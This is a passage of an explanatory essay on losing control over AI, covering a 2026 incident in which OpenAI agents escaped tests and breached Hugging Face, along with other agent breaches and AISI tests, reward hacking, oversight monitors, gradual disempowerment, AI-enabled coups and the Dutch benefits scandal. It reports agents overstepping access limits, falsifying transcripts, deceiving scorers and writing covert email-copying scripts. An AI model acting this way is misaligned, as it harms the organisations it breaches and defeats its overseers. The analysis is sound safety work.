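Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

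The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. They didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests of the method, but careful falsification would have been much harder to find.

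Nobody knows when the agents would have stopped on their own, either. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. They had not yet submitted their work, so nobody saw what they would have done with their access after reaching their goal.

### Other incidents and tests in 2026

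Other companies have had similar failures. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and reached real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. One of the models planted software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured these tests. If an agent is told to attack practice targets and a setup error lets it reach real ones, it may be following its instructions fairly closely when it attacks them. In that case, most of the fault lies with whoever set up the test.

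The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents for this kind of behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, and that one attempt involved tricking a person into running malicious code. According to Cross, agents acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 15%. These figures are for AISI's tasks and can't be generalised to ordinary use.

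AISI also tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The test was entirely simulated, and OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were turned off. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that others will install. Without being asked, Astra completed one on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

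AISI's results seem to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in simulated coding work. But Astra may behave better in routine work and worse in cyber tests. It may also be more capable. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts while Astra nearly always succeeded, the results would look much like AISI's. A successful attack would do the same harm even if Astra was no more inclined than Sol to attempt it.

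Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is some evidence that companies will act on such results when a release is at stake. In November, Inc. Russia reported that the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was uncertain, but OpenAI had not confirmed that any delay was connected with the incidents.

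It is hard to say how common these failures are. Axios reported that companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September (cited by Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the complaint cites at least 80 cases in which agents went beyond their limits. The complaint also alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the July attack. OpenAI rejects the accusations, which no court has yet tested, and objects that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem.

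Counts like these are hard to interpret without the total number of runs. 50,000 episodes would be one in 20 among a million runs, but one in 20,000 among a billion. Even the lower rate would not reduce the harm to an organisation whose systems an agent had broken into.

So far the damage has also been limited. Stix and colleagues call an event a "deviation" if it does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and a "bounded" loss of control if it does great damage and may be very costly to stop. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but probably still a deviation.

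### Power-seeking or task fixation?

Some people see these incidents as early signs that AI agents will seek power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening" and pointed out that OpenAI's agents had taken over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. He fears that people will not be able to keep power over machines far more capable than they are.

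Others think the agents were fixated on tasks they couldn't complete, in tests that were badly set up. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise calls the attack a by-product of its models' attempts to solve the test.

Passwords and administrator rights are useful for almost any goal, so even an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has a reason to acquire them. Seeing an agent acquire them therefore doesn't show which goal it is pursuing. An agent trying only to pass the test and one with a further goal should differ more in what they do once access stops being useful for the task.

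| Situation | Task fixation predicts | Power-seeking predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can easily do the task by permitted means | It rarely goes beyond its limits | It sometimes gathers access anyway |
| New access turns out to be useless for the task | It loses interest | It keeps the access for later |
| The agent can get full credit by reporting that the task is impossible | It usually reports this and stops | It may report this and still gather access |
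| People try to shut it down after it has finished | It lets them | It resists or hides |

The evidence from July mostly fits task fixation. Agents with unsolved tasks dominated the message board. The agent that had organised much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test. Agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer they imagined, but very rarely wrote about hiding from people.

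Some of the evidence fits less well. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials, and some wanted to make the whole group more capable. They may have expected this to help with their tasks eventually, but the further an agent's preparations get from its task, the harder it is to tell the two readings apart. The shutdown on 12 July also removed the best opportunity to see what the coordinators would do after they succeeded.

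Researchers could settle the question by giving agents solvable tasks and leaving passwords the agents don't need within reach, provided that the agents don't recognise the test. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate either question.

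Task fixation would not be a very reassuring explanation, because it would mean we should expect trouble wherever an agent gets stuck. The earliest breakout attempt that OpenAI describes happened in May, during training on a task unrelated to cybersecurity. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, so it tried to get onto the internet through the software service. The agent that breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal was also looking for information that the site had blocked. Similarly, an accountant's agent that can't open a client's bank records could use a password it finds in an old email.

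The two interpretations call for different remedies. If agents are fixated on their tasks, developers can prevent a lot of harm by removing impossible tasks, setting time limits and giving agents an acceptable way to stop. But if agents seek power for its own sake, these measures will give them fewer opportunities to act on that goal but won't change it.

### What has training fixed?

OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. This helps, but only with hacks that someone noticed. When the company re-examined old training runs after the attack, it found others it had missed.

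Instructions seem to help a lot. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model broke into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. If the rate fell from 3% to 0.03%, for example, there would still be about 300 cases in a million runs. The result suggests that the tendency remained in the model and that the product's instructions suppressed it. OpenAI's research runs in July didn't have those instructions.

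Penalising cheating in training is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a task, 0 for failing and −3 if the developer catches it cheating, which happens with probability *q*. On an impossible task, an honest attempt earns nothing, while cheating earns on average

(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 1 − 4*q*

Training therefore rewards cheating whenever the developer catches less than a quarter of it. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but training still rewards the cheats the developer is worst at catching, so the model may learn to cheat less visibly.

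The developer could also give half a point for reporting that a task is impossible. Cheating would then score higher on average only if the developer caught less than an eighth of it. But the model would also score higher on average by giving up on any task it had less than an even chance of solving. To avoid this, the developer has to know which tasks are impossible, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Users also sometimes want shortcuts, so it isn't always clear what to penalise.

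Training against one fault may cause another. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. The agent wrote the scripts after its context, the working record of its task, was reset, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training its models to resist prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in what a model reads.

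OpenAI now plans to discourage unsafe behaviour throughout training, train models to be more honest about what they have done, and intervene in a training run when misbehaviour passes a set threshold. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after the breach, when it already knew what the monitors needed to find.

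Organisations that use agents can't retrain them, but they can restrict what an agent can do. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that, since the attack, several American banks have been keeping passwords and activity records out of their agents' reach, limiting how long agents can work, and preparing to continue without an agent if they have to shut it down. These limits help whether an agent is fixated on its task or seeking power. The time limit also fits OpenAI's finding that agents went further astray the longer they worked.

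Such limits make agents less useful, since an agent that must stop after an hour can't finish a job that takes a day. The limits can also fail. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access in July, but they got out through a service OpenAI had given them for their work. A bank therefore has to check both the systems an agent is allowed to use and what it could reach through them.

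## Would institutions still serve people if they needed them less?

Companies, governments, newspapers and other institutions, like AI agents, can have goals that diverge from those of the people who rely on them. A bakery sells bread to make a profit, and a minister may build a hospital to win votes. People still get bread and hospitals because the bakery needs customers and workers, and the minister needs taxpayers and voters. If AI took over most of what these people contribute, institutions would have less reason to serve them, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

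Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of civilisation in this way without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large institutions serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because institutions need human work and thought.
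3. If AI does more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect each other, so people who lose influence over one may lose influence over the others.
6. If all three drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

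A strike shows how being needed gives people influence. Suppose the delivery company's drivers want it to stop sending heavy trucks past a school, and the safer route would cost an extra $2 million a year. If the drivers carry every parcel, a strike costs the company $1 million a day, so a two-day strike costs as much as a year of using the safer route. If driverless trucks carry 90% of the parcels, a strike costs only $100,000 a day and would have to last 20 days to cost as much. The drivers still have the right to strike, but striking gives them much less influence over the company.

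Competition makes this hard to avoid. If a rival's driverless deliveries cost 10% less and customers switch, a manager may have to let her drivers go even if she wants to keep them.

| | What it needs from people now | What could replace them | What people would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | AI workers, sales to other companies | Shares, savings, choice of what to buy |
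| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials | Taxes on AI companies, automated policing and administration | Votes, legal rights |
| Culture | Authors, performers, attention | AI-generated work and AI companions | Choice of what to read and watch |

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's spending buys everything the economy produces, and then output grows tenfold while their total income doubles. People are twice as rich, but their spending now buys only a fifth of output. Companies sell mostly to other companies and have less reason to care what people want. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford what they need, for instance because data centre operators outbid them for land and electricity.

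The first losses could come well before AI can work alone. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with other people who use AI. A reporter who checks two stories a day may lose her job to one who publishes 20 AI drafts, even if readers would, on reflection, prefer the checked stories. Newspapers would still employ people, but their work would reflect less of what people value.

### Who pays for the state?

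Governments in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, get about half of their tax revenue from labour on average, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). Personal income tax supplied about 24.5% of revenue in 2023, based on figures in OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) (36.4% from all income taxes, minus 11.9% from corporate tax). Social security contributions make up most of the rest of labour's share. That share is approximate because personal income tax also falls on pensions and investments.

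Replacing a worker with AI can therefore cost the state money even if the company becomes more profitable. In 2025 a typical single worker's taxes and contributions came to 35.1% of what it cost to employ them, or about $21,000 on a job that costs the employer $60,000. If AI does the job for $20,000, the company's profit rises by $40,000, and a 25% tax on that brings in $10,000. To collect as much as before, the government would have to take 53% of the extra profit. The AI's supplier might also pay tax in that country, but the government would probably have to support the worker too.

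Profits are also a less steady source of revenue than wages. OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* shows that Norway's corporate tax revenue fell by 2.2% of GDP in a single year, and Korea's by 1.1% of GDP. A government can adjust its tax rates and save for bad years, so automation doesn't have to bankrupt it. But a finance minister who relies on a few AI companies for revenue has more reason to worry about those companies leaving and less reason to worry about whether people have work.

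### How far does the oil comparison go?

Some governments get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' earnings. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a warning, because a ruler who doesn't need taxpayers has less reason to bargain with them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty.

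Saudi Arabia and Oman don't need much tax from their citizens, yet they spend heavily on public jobs, subsidies and healthcare for them. These governments seem to want their citizens' consent and use this spending to get it. But the citizens have little say in how the state is run. These examples therefore give more reason to fear that people will be comfortable but powerless than to fear mass poverty.

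Norway is harder for the theory to explain. It was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Having strong institutions before the money arrives may matter more than where the money comes from, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But the Gulf states depend heavily on foreign workers, who have few political rights. Being needed gives people little influence if their employer can easily replace them or send them home.

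Oil also differs from AI in two ways that make AI look worse. A government can tax an oil field because it can't move, but an AI company may be able to run its computers and report its profits abroad. Many countries could therefore lose wages to AI without getting any of the revenue. Oil money can also pay soldiers and tax inspectors but can't replace them, so even the richest oil state still needs people to obey its orders.

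### Culture

In culture, AI can replace the people who make things sooner than it can replace their audience. A website full of AI-written stories still needs human readers if it makes money from advertisements aimed at people. This should give readers influence, but the stories that hold their attention are often not the ones they would choose on reflection. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will speed up the competition for attention and exploit people's weaknesses.

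Chin and colleagues describe evidence that software that selects posts can change political attitudes. In a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on the algorithmic feed moved people towards conservative positions and made them more likely to follow right-wing accounts. The shift persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. By contrast, the effects of one conversation with a persuasive AI mostly wore off within months. Perhaps the feed's effect lasted because people kept following the accounts it had shown them.

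*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins with culture. On this account, bad culture leads to bad politics, which leads to weak regulation and faster adoption of AI, which damages culture further. The paper claims that feeds have already changed election outcomes, but the source it cites is from 2014. The experiment on X measured attitudes, not votes, and doesn't show that changed attitudes led to weaker regulation. The spiral could just as well begin with wages or taxes.

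### When one institution can't correct another

People often use one institution to restrain another. Voters get the state to regulate a company, and newspapers expose a minister who takes bribes. AI could weaken several of these checks at once. Suppose one company pays a tenth of a country's taxes, runs the software in the country's benefits office and owns the most popular news assistant there. A minister who tried to regulate the company would risk losing revenue, disrupting benefits and getting less favourable coverage.

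The supply of AI is already concentrated in a few companies. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language model use that businesses bought through APIs, which connect a business's software to a supplier's models. That doesn't show that the three companies have used their position against anyone. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an organisation with no workable alternative finds it hard to switch an AI system off, even if it has the right to.

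Losses in one area build into a spiral only if each causes a large enough loss in another. If each loss causes another half as large, the total is twice the first loss, and if each causes another nine tenths as large, the total is ten times the first. If each is at least as large as the last, the losses continue until something outside the cycle stops them. Nobody has measured these effects for the economy, the state and culture, so the argument shows only that a spiral is possible. People can also react in time, for example by electing a government that breaks up the company.

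### Power without followers

Gradual disempowerment could leave nobody in control. AI could also concentrate control in a few people, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in the report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson discusses the report in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

Anyone who seizes power needs help. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to keep ministries open and engineers to keep the power on. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to two, the chance rises to 81%. Real commanders influence each other, since one refusal may encourage or frighten others, so these numbers only illustrate why the number of people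 who can refuse matters.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Someone could secretly train a system to be loyal to them and sell it to an army or a government. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could be the only people with access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

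AI could also make a coup harder, if developers train it to refuse illegal orders. But copies of one model tend to refuse or comply together, so twenty copies with a 10% chance of refusing would stop the plot only about 10% of the time, while the 20 commanders would stop it 88% of the time. The model would have to refuse 88% of the time to be as good a safeguard as the commanders. Training might achieve that, but the plotters might control the training. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and to share powerful systems among several groups.

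This danger is connected to that of misaligned AI agents. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, one participant argues that people who attempt such a coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. They would have to trust the AI with a lot of power, and they couldn't easily use other people to check it. This seems right, although a well-aligned AI might hand the power to the plotters, which everyone else would still fear.

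### What has happened so far?

Tax data do not yet show that governments need workers less. OECD (2025) reported that labour taxes had driven tax revenue to a record in 2024. Social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data, and personal income tax revenue rose in 28. The tax burden on a typical single worker rose again in 2025, from 34.9% to 35.1% of employment costs, the highest since 2016. These figures show how much governments rely on workers, but because governments were raising money for defence and ageing populations, they don't show whether AI has begun to change that reliance. *Financing of Social Protection* (OECD, September 2026) still described AI's effects on jobs and wages as uncertain.

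Evidence from employers is mixed. Employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, though AI may not be the main cause. Some companies that cut staff, including Klarna, found that they still needed them. Chin and colleagues report that Amazon's online store failed several times within days in March 2026, after the company had made its coding agent Kiro mandatory for most engineers and cut many corporate jobs. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon disputed that its AI tools were at fault. The software company whose engineers used AI to triple their output had more code reviewers afterwards. A high rate of AI adoption is weak evidence for disempowerment, because a company can adopt AI without needing fewer people.

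Governments use AI too, but officials remain in charge. In 2025 Albania appointed a chatbot, Diella, as a minister, though Chin and colleagues say only that it took over decisions "at least on paper". The same year, an American general, William Taylor, said he consulted ChatGPT about decisions affecting thousands of soldiers. In the most harmful case they mention, Dutch authorities used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag applicants for benefits as high-risk, and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The families could not stop this for years, which shows how little influence poor people can have even when the state needs workers. But the government eventually resigned over the scandal.

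The response to OpenAI's escaped agents is also evidence that people still have influence. Australia's parliament questioned the company's executives, and California's attorney general sued it. Neither has yet forced the company to change much, but governments that no longer answered to the public would probably have done less.

### Votes, shares and pensions

The most obvious objection is that people will keep their votes and their property. Most pensioners no longer work, yet governments in rich countries spend large sums on their pensions and healthcare, partly because they vote. Chin and colleagues describe voting as a limit on a government's effective variety, because a government can't do whatever it likes and stay in power. If votes protect pensioners, they might also protect everyone else after automation.

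Kulveit and colleagues would reply that formal power needs practical pressure to back it. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would refuse to help it stay, and because strikes would make the country hard to run. AI could weaken these pressures without any change to election law. Today's pensioners also live alongside workers the state needs, and many of those workers are pensioners' children or expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen how a state treats its citizens when it needs hardly any of them, so the treatment of pensioners is encouraging evidence but doesn't settle the question.

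Property gives people a similar but less equal form of protection. If most families owned shares in the companies that run AI, they could live on the profits and vote at shareholder meetings. But many families own little, and shareholders who tell their company to keep its human staff may see it lose customers to a cheaper rival. Shareholders also rely on courts and police, so their property protects them only as long as the state enforces their ownership.

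### Wouldn't aligned AI warn people?

Honest and capable AI advisers could warn people about all this, but people can see a danger and still be unable to avoid it alone. Suppose two delivery companies each earn $5 million a year with human drivers. If only one automates, it earns $7 million and the other $1 million. If both automate, they compete on price and earn $3 million each.

An honest AI adviser would tell each manager to automate, because she earns more by doing so whatever her rival does. It would add that both companies will end up worse off, but that she can't prevent this by keeping her own drivers. Preventing it would take a rule that binds both companies, which usually requires a government. So the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on AI being misaligned.

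Good AI advisers could still help a lot. AI capable enough to replace managers might also be good at designing rules that rivals would accept, or at showing voters what a law would do. This help is most useful while people still have enough influence to act on it. How much it would help therefore depends on whether the advisers' warnings come early enough, which is hard to know in advance.

### What about earlier machines?

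Machines have replaced human work for more than two centuries, yet over the same period ordinary people in many countries gained influence instead of becoming powerless. They won the vote, formed unions and got public schools.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, mostly physical, and people moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. AI could eventually do the new jobs as well. This difference matters most if AI becomes able to do nearly everything. Until then, the few people it can't replace may have more influence than before. If the delivery company's driverless trucks depend on ten technicians it can't replace, a strike by the technicians would cost it $900,000 a day, far more than a strike by the remaining drivers. But the technicians might not care about trucks passing the school, so their influence wouldn't necessarily help anyone else.

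*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh (2025) for a related assumption, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But AI companies need investors, electricity, chips and public tolerance. Mass unemployment or failing institutions could cut off any of these before people had lost much of their influence. Such an interruption might be very unpleasant, and it could come too late, but anyone proposing a scenario that ends in permanent disempowerment has to explain why the interruption doesn't happen.

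### How people could stay influential

*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to be passed before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for benefits, but it would also make the government depend on AI use for revenue, the same kind of dependence the paper describes in oil states. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring that the money go to citizens automatically, so that ministers couldn't spend it on something else, though a later government might still change the law.

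Chin and colleagues suggest borrowing from bank regulation. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required the largest banks to hold more capital the more important they are to the world's financial system. Regulators keep the strictest category empty to discourage banks from growing into it. Governments could put heavier obligations on AI companies as more of society depends on them. This would leave people with more suppliers to choose from, but it wouldn't help a worker whose job every supplier's AI can do.

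Keeping a fallback for AI also gives people bargaining power. If a benefits office regularly pays one region's claims without AI, a minister can credibly threaten to drop the office's AI supplier.

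## How do these failures combine?

A biased sensor does little harm if someone checks its readings, and a harsh decision does less harm if people can get it reversed. People are most likely to suffer a serious loss when several of these protections fail together, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The scandal predated generative AI, and an algorithm was only one of its causes.

### The Dutch benefits scandal, step by step

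Since 2005 the Dutch tax office has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how the office came to treat many of these parents as criminals. After it emerged in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits, ministers demanded tougher action against fraud.

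The office used a self-learning model to select suspicious applications. The model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including Dutch citizenship. The country's data protection authority ruled that using citizenship this way was discriminatory. The office also used data on second nationalities for automatic risk classification, although it didn't need the data, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. It should have deleted these records in 2014, but in May 2018 it still had them for more than 1.4 million people, as NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports.

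A separate fraud blacklist had 270,000 people on it. The Associated Press's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) quotes the chairman of the Dutch data protection authority as saying that the tax office had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters for more than six years.

Officials checked the applications that the model selected, but this gave parents little protection. Automation bias may have played a part, but officials also suspected families for reasons that had nothing to do with the model. A special team investigated childcare organisations, and the office then stopped payments to whole groups of their customers, sometimes before investigating any individual parent. Senior officials said that 80% of such parents were in the wrong and 20% in the right, but they had no data to support these figures. Even if the figures had been correct, about 46 of the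 232 families whose payments the office stopped in one of these cases would have done nothing wrong.

The office also treated small mistakes as harshly as fraud. If a signature was missing, or a parent hadn't paid their full share of the cost, the office could demand the whole year's allowance back. For example, a parent who received €10,000 and still owed the childminder €200 could have to repay the full €10,000. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

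Parents could object, but the office handled objections slowly and didn't keep the reviews independent of whoever had made the first decision. If officials judged that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and required 24 equal monthly instalments. On a debt of €10,000, that would be about €417 a month. They rejected around two thirds of requests for personal plans on these grounds. The highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

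By then the office also had a financial reason to keep recovering money from an allowance meant to help parents pay for childcare. In 2013 the finance ministry arranged for it to receive €25 million for extra checks, which it had to recoup every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. A second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), concluded that such arrangements encouraged officials to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

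Ministers could have intervened, but their own information was poor. In a March 2017 memo, an official acknowledged the office's errors in one group of cases and argued for compensation. Nobody passed the memo on to the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes. That September he told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

It's hard to say how much of this harm the model caused. The 2020 inquiry's remit excluded risk profiles and blacklists, so it didn't establish how many families came under suspicion because of them. Dropping the citizenship indicator would have removed one source of discrimination, but the model would still have sent some honest parents into a process they had little chance of getting out of.

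### One event, several categories

The yearly savings target can count as a misaligned goal, because it worked against the purpose of the allowance. It can also be a bad decision by the ministry that set it. Chin and colleagues point out that a decision at one level of an organisation often becomes a goal at the level below, so their four requirements for control overlap.

Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA lost shortly after launch in 1986. A rubber seal failed on an unusually cold morning and let hot gas escape. If we take the launch date as given, the shuttle lacked requisite variety, because the seal couldn't cope with the cold. But NASA was also under pressure to fly 24 missions a year, so its goal of launching quickly was misaligned with its goal of launching safely. Elsewhere, the paper uses *Challenger* as an example of poor decision-making,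 since engineers had identified the danger and managers launched anyway. All three descriptions are true, and each suggests a different remedy, such as a better seal, a slower schedule or a right for engineers to stop a launch.

Counting failures by type can mislead when some incidents involve more than one type. Suppose researchers study 100 incidents, of which 40 involved only bad information, 20 involved only misaligned goals and 40 involved both. If they count the mixed cases as information failures, bad information will seem to be the main problem, by 80 incidents to 20. If they count them as goal failures, misaligned goals will seem to be the main problem, by 60 to 40.

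If the researchers counted the mixed incidents twice, the totals would add up to 140 and still wouldn't show how much each remedy would help. Better information would have prevented 80 incidents if the mixed ones required both faults, but only 40 if either fault was enough to cause them. To choose between remedies, the researchers have to ask whether each mixed incident would still have happened if one fault had been absent.

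### The arithmetic of a chain

To stay in control, people must be able to set and change goals, run a working control loop, have enough variety of response, and keep their subsystems aligned, all at the same time. If each of these four requirements is met 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four are met together 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. If AI lowered each to 85%, all four would be met together only about 52% of the time.

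| Each requirement is met | All four are met | All six are met |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 96% | 94% |
| 95% of the time | 81% | 74% |
| 85% of the time | 52% | 38% |

The last column splits the control loop into sensing, deciding and intervening, which makes six requirements. This changes the result even though the organisation is the same, because we assumed the same reliability for smaller parts. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often anyone is in control. They show that several modest declines can combine into a large one, and that fixing a single weakness may not help much. If four requirements are each met 85% of the time and we make one of them perfect, the share of the time that all four are met rises only from 52% to 61%.

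A second chance helps more. If each attempt independently succeeds 52% of the time, and people can notice a failure and try once more, they succeed about 77% of the time overall. An appeal should provide this second chance, which is why it mattered so much that Dutch parents had no effective way to appeal.

### When one supplier serves every stage

The calculation assumes that the requirements fail independently. That is unlikely if an organisation uses one supplier's AI to gather information, make decisions and check the results.

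Sharing a supplier can make the chain more reliable. If all four requirements depend on the same AI, and they fail only when it fails, they are all met 95% of the time instead of 81%, because the failures coincide. But sharing a supplier can weaken backups and checks, which help only if they keep working when the first system fails. Suppose an AI gets 5% of decisions wrong and a second AI overlooks 5% of those mistakes. Out of 10,000 decisions, 500 are wrong and 25 get through. If the second AI is a copy of the first and shares all its blind spots, all 500 could get through. Products from different suppliers may also share some blind spots, especially if the developers trained them on similar text, so the real number would probably be between 25 and 500.

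Dependence on one supplier also makes organisations fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals each lose their AI on 1% of days. If their outages are independent, an average of one hospital is affected each day, and the chance that ten or more are affected on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all depend on the same supplier, the average is still one a day, but all 100 lose their AI at once on three or four days a year. Each hospital's records would look the same in both cases, so a hospital can't detect this risk by studying its own outages.

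Three companies supplied an estimated 88% of businesses' API use in 2025, which suggests that such overlaps are common. Even if the three had equal shares, two units of use picked at random would come from the same supplier at least a quarter of the time. But the estimate is a year old in a fast-moving market, and it doesn't show how many businesses use one company for every stage, or how many could switch to another during an outage.

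### Tighter rules or more room to respond?

An organisation can try to prevent these failures by restricting its subsystems, but rules that keep a subsystem aligned usually take away some of the responses it might need. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment.

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 unusual claims a month, and its staff have time to handle or check 250.

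| | Strict rules for the AI agent | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the agent settles | 600 | 900 |
| Its serious mistakes | 3 | 27 |
| Claims left for staff | 400 | 100 |
| Claims nobody answers | 150 | 0 |
| Agent decisions staff can check | 0 | 150 |

Under the looser rules, staff who check 150 of the agent's decisions at random would find four or five of its 27 mistakes. The office therefore has to choose between leaving 150 claims unanswered and letting about 20 additional serious mistakes through. Ashby's law can't determine which is worse, because that depends on what the mistakes do to people and whether those people can get them corrected.

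Tighter rules can also provoke new conflicts. In an example by Chin and colleagues, a delivery company tries to bring its drivers into line by tying their pay to the number of parcels they deliver. The drivers form a union to win back some freedom, but union members and other drivers then come into conflict over unequal pay, which gives the company another dispute to manage.

The Dutch case also shows that the trade-off isn't universal. In 2004 government advisers recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because it wanted the office to work like a machine, and exceptions would interfere with that. The clause would have both given officials more ways to respond and helped them serve the purpose of the allowance. It might not have been enough on its own, since many officials assumed that parents were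 acting in bad faith. In 2009 the government's lawyer told the office that it could reduce an allowance instead of cancelling it, but the office chose the stricter option.

### Cycles that weaken oversight

An AI system, unlike a thermostat, can affect the people and organisations that are supposed to supervise it. Agents can tamper with the logs their developers rely on. Companies can use AI to lobby against regulation, and AI-generated propaganda can distort the debates in which voters decide what regulation they want. If any of these weakens oversight, the next failure is more likely to go unnoticed and may weaken oversight further. On this view, a large loss of control is more likely to be a series of smaller failures than a single event.

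Automating AI research could start such a cycle even if every system behaved well, because a company with fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers. As an illustration, suppose a company has 500 researchers, and each has a 1% chance of reporting a serious safety problem to the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. If AI replaces 450 of them, the chance falls to about 39%. Regulators would then hear about fewer problems and have weaker grounds for new rules, which would make it easier for the company to automate the remaining jobs.

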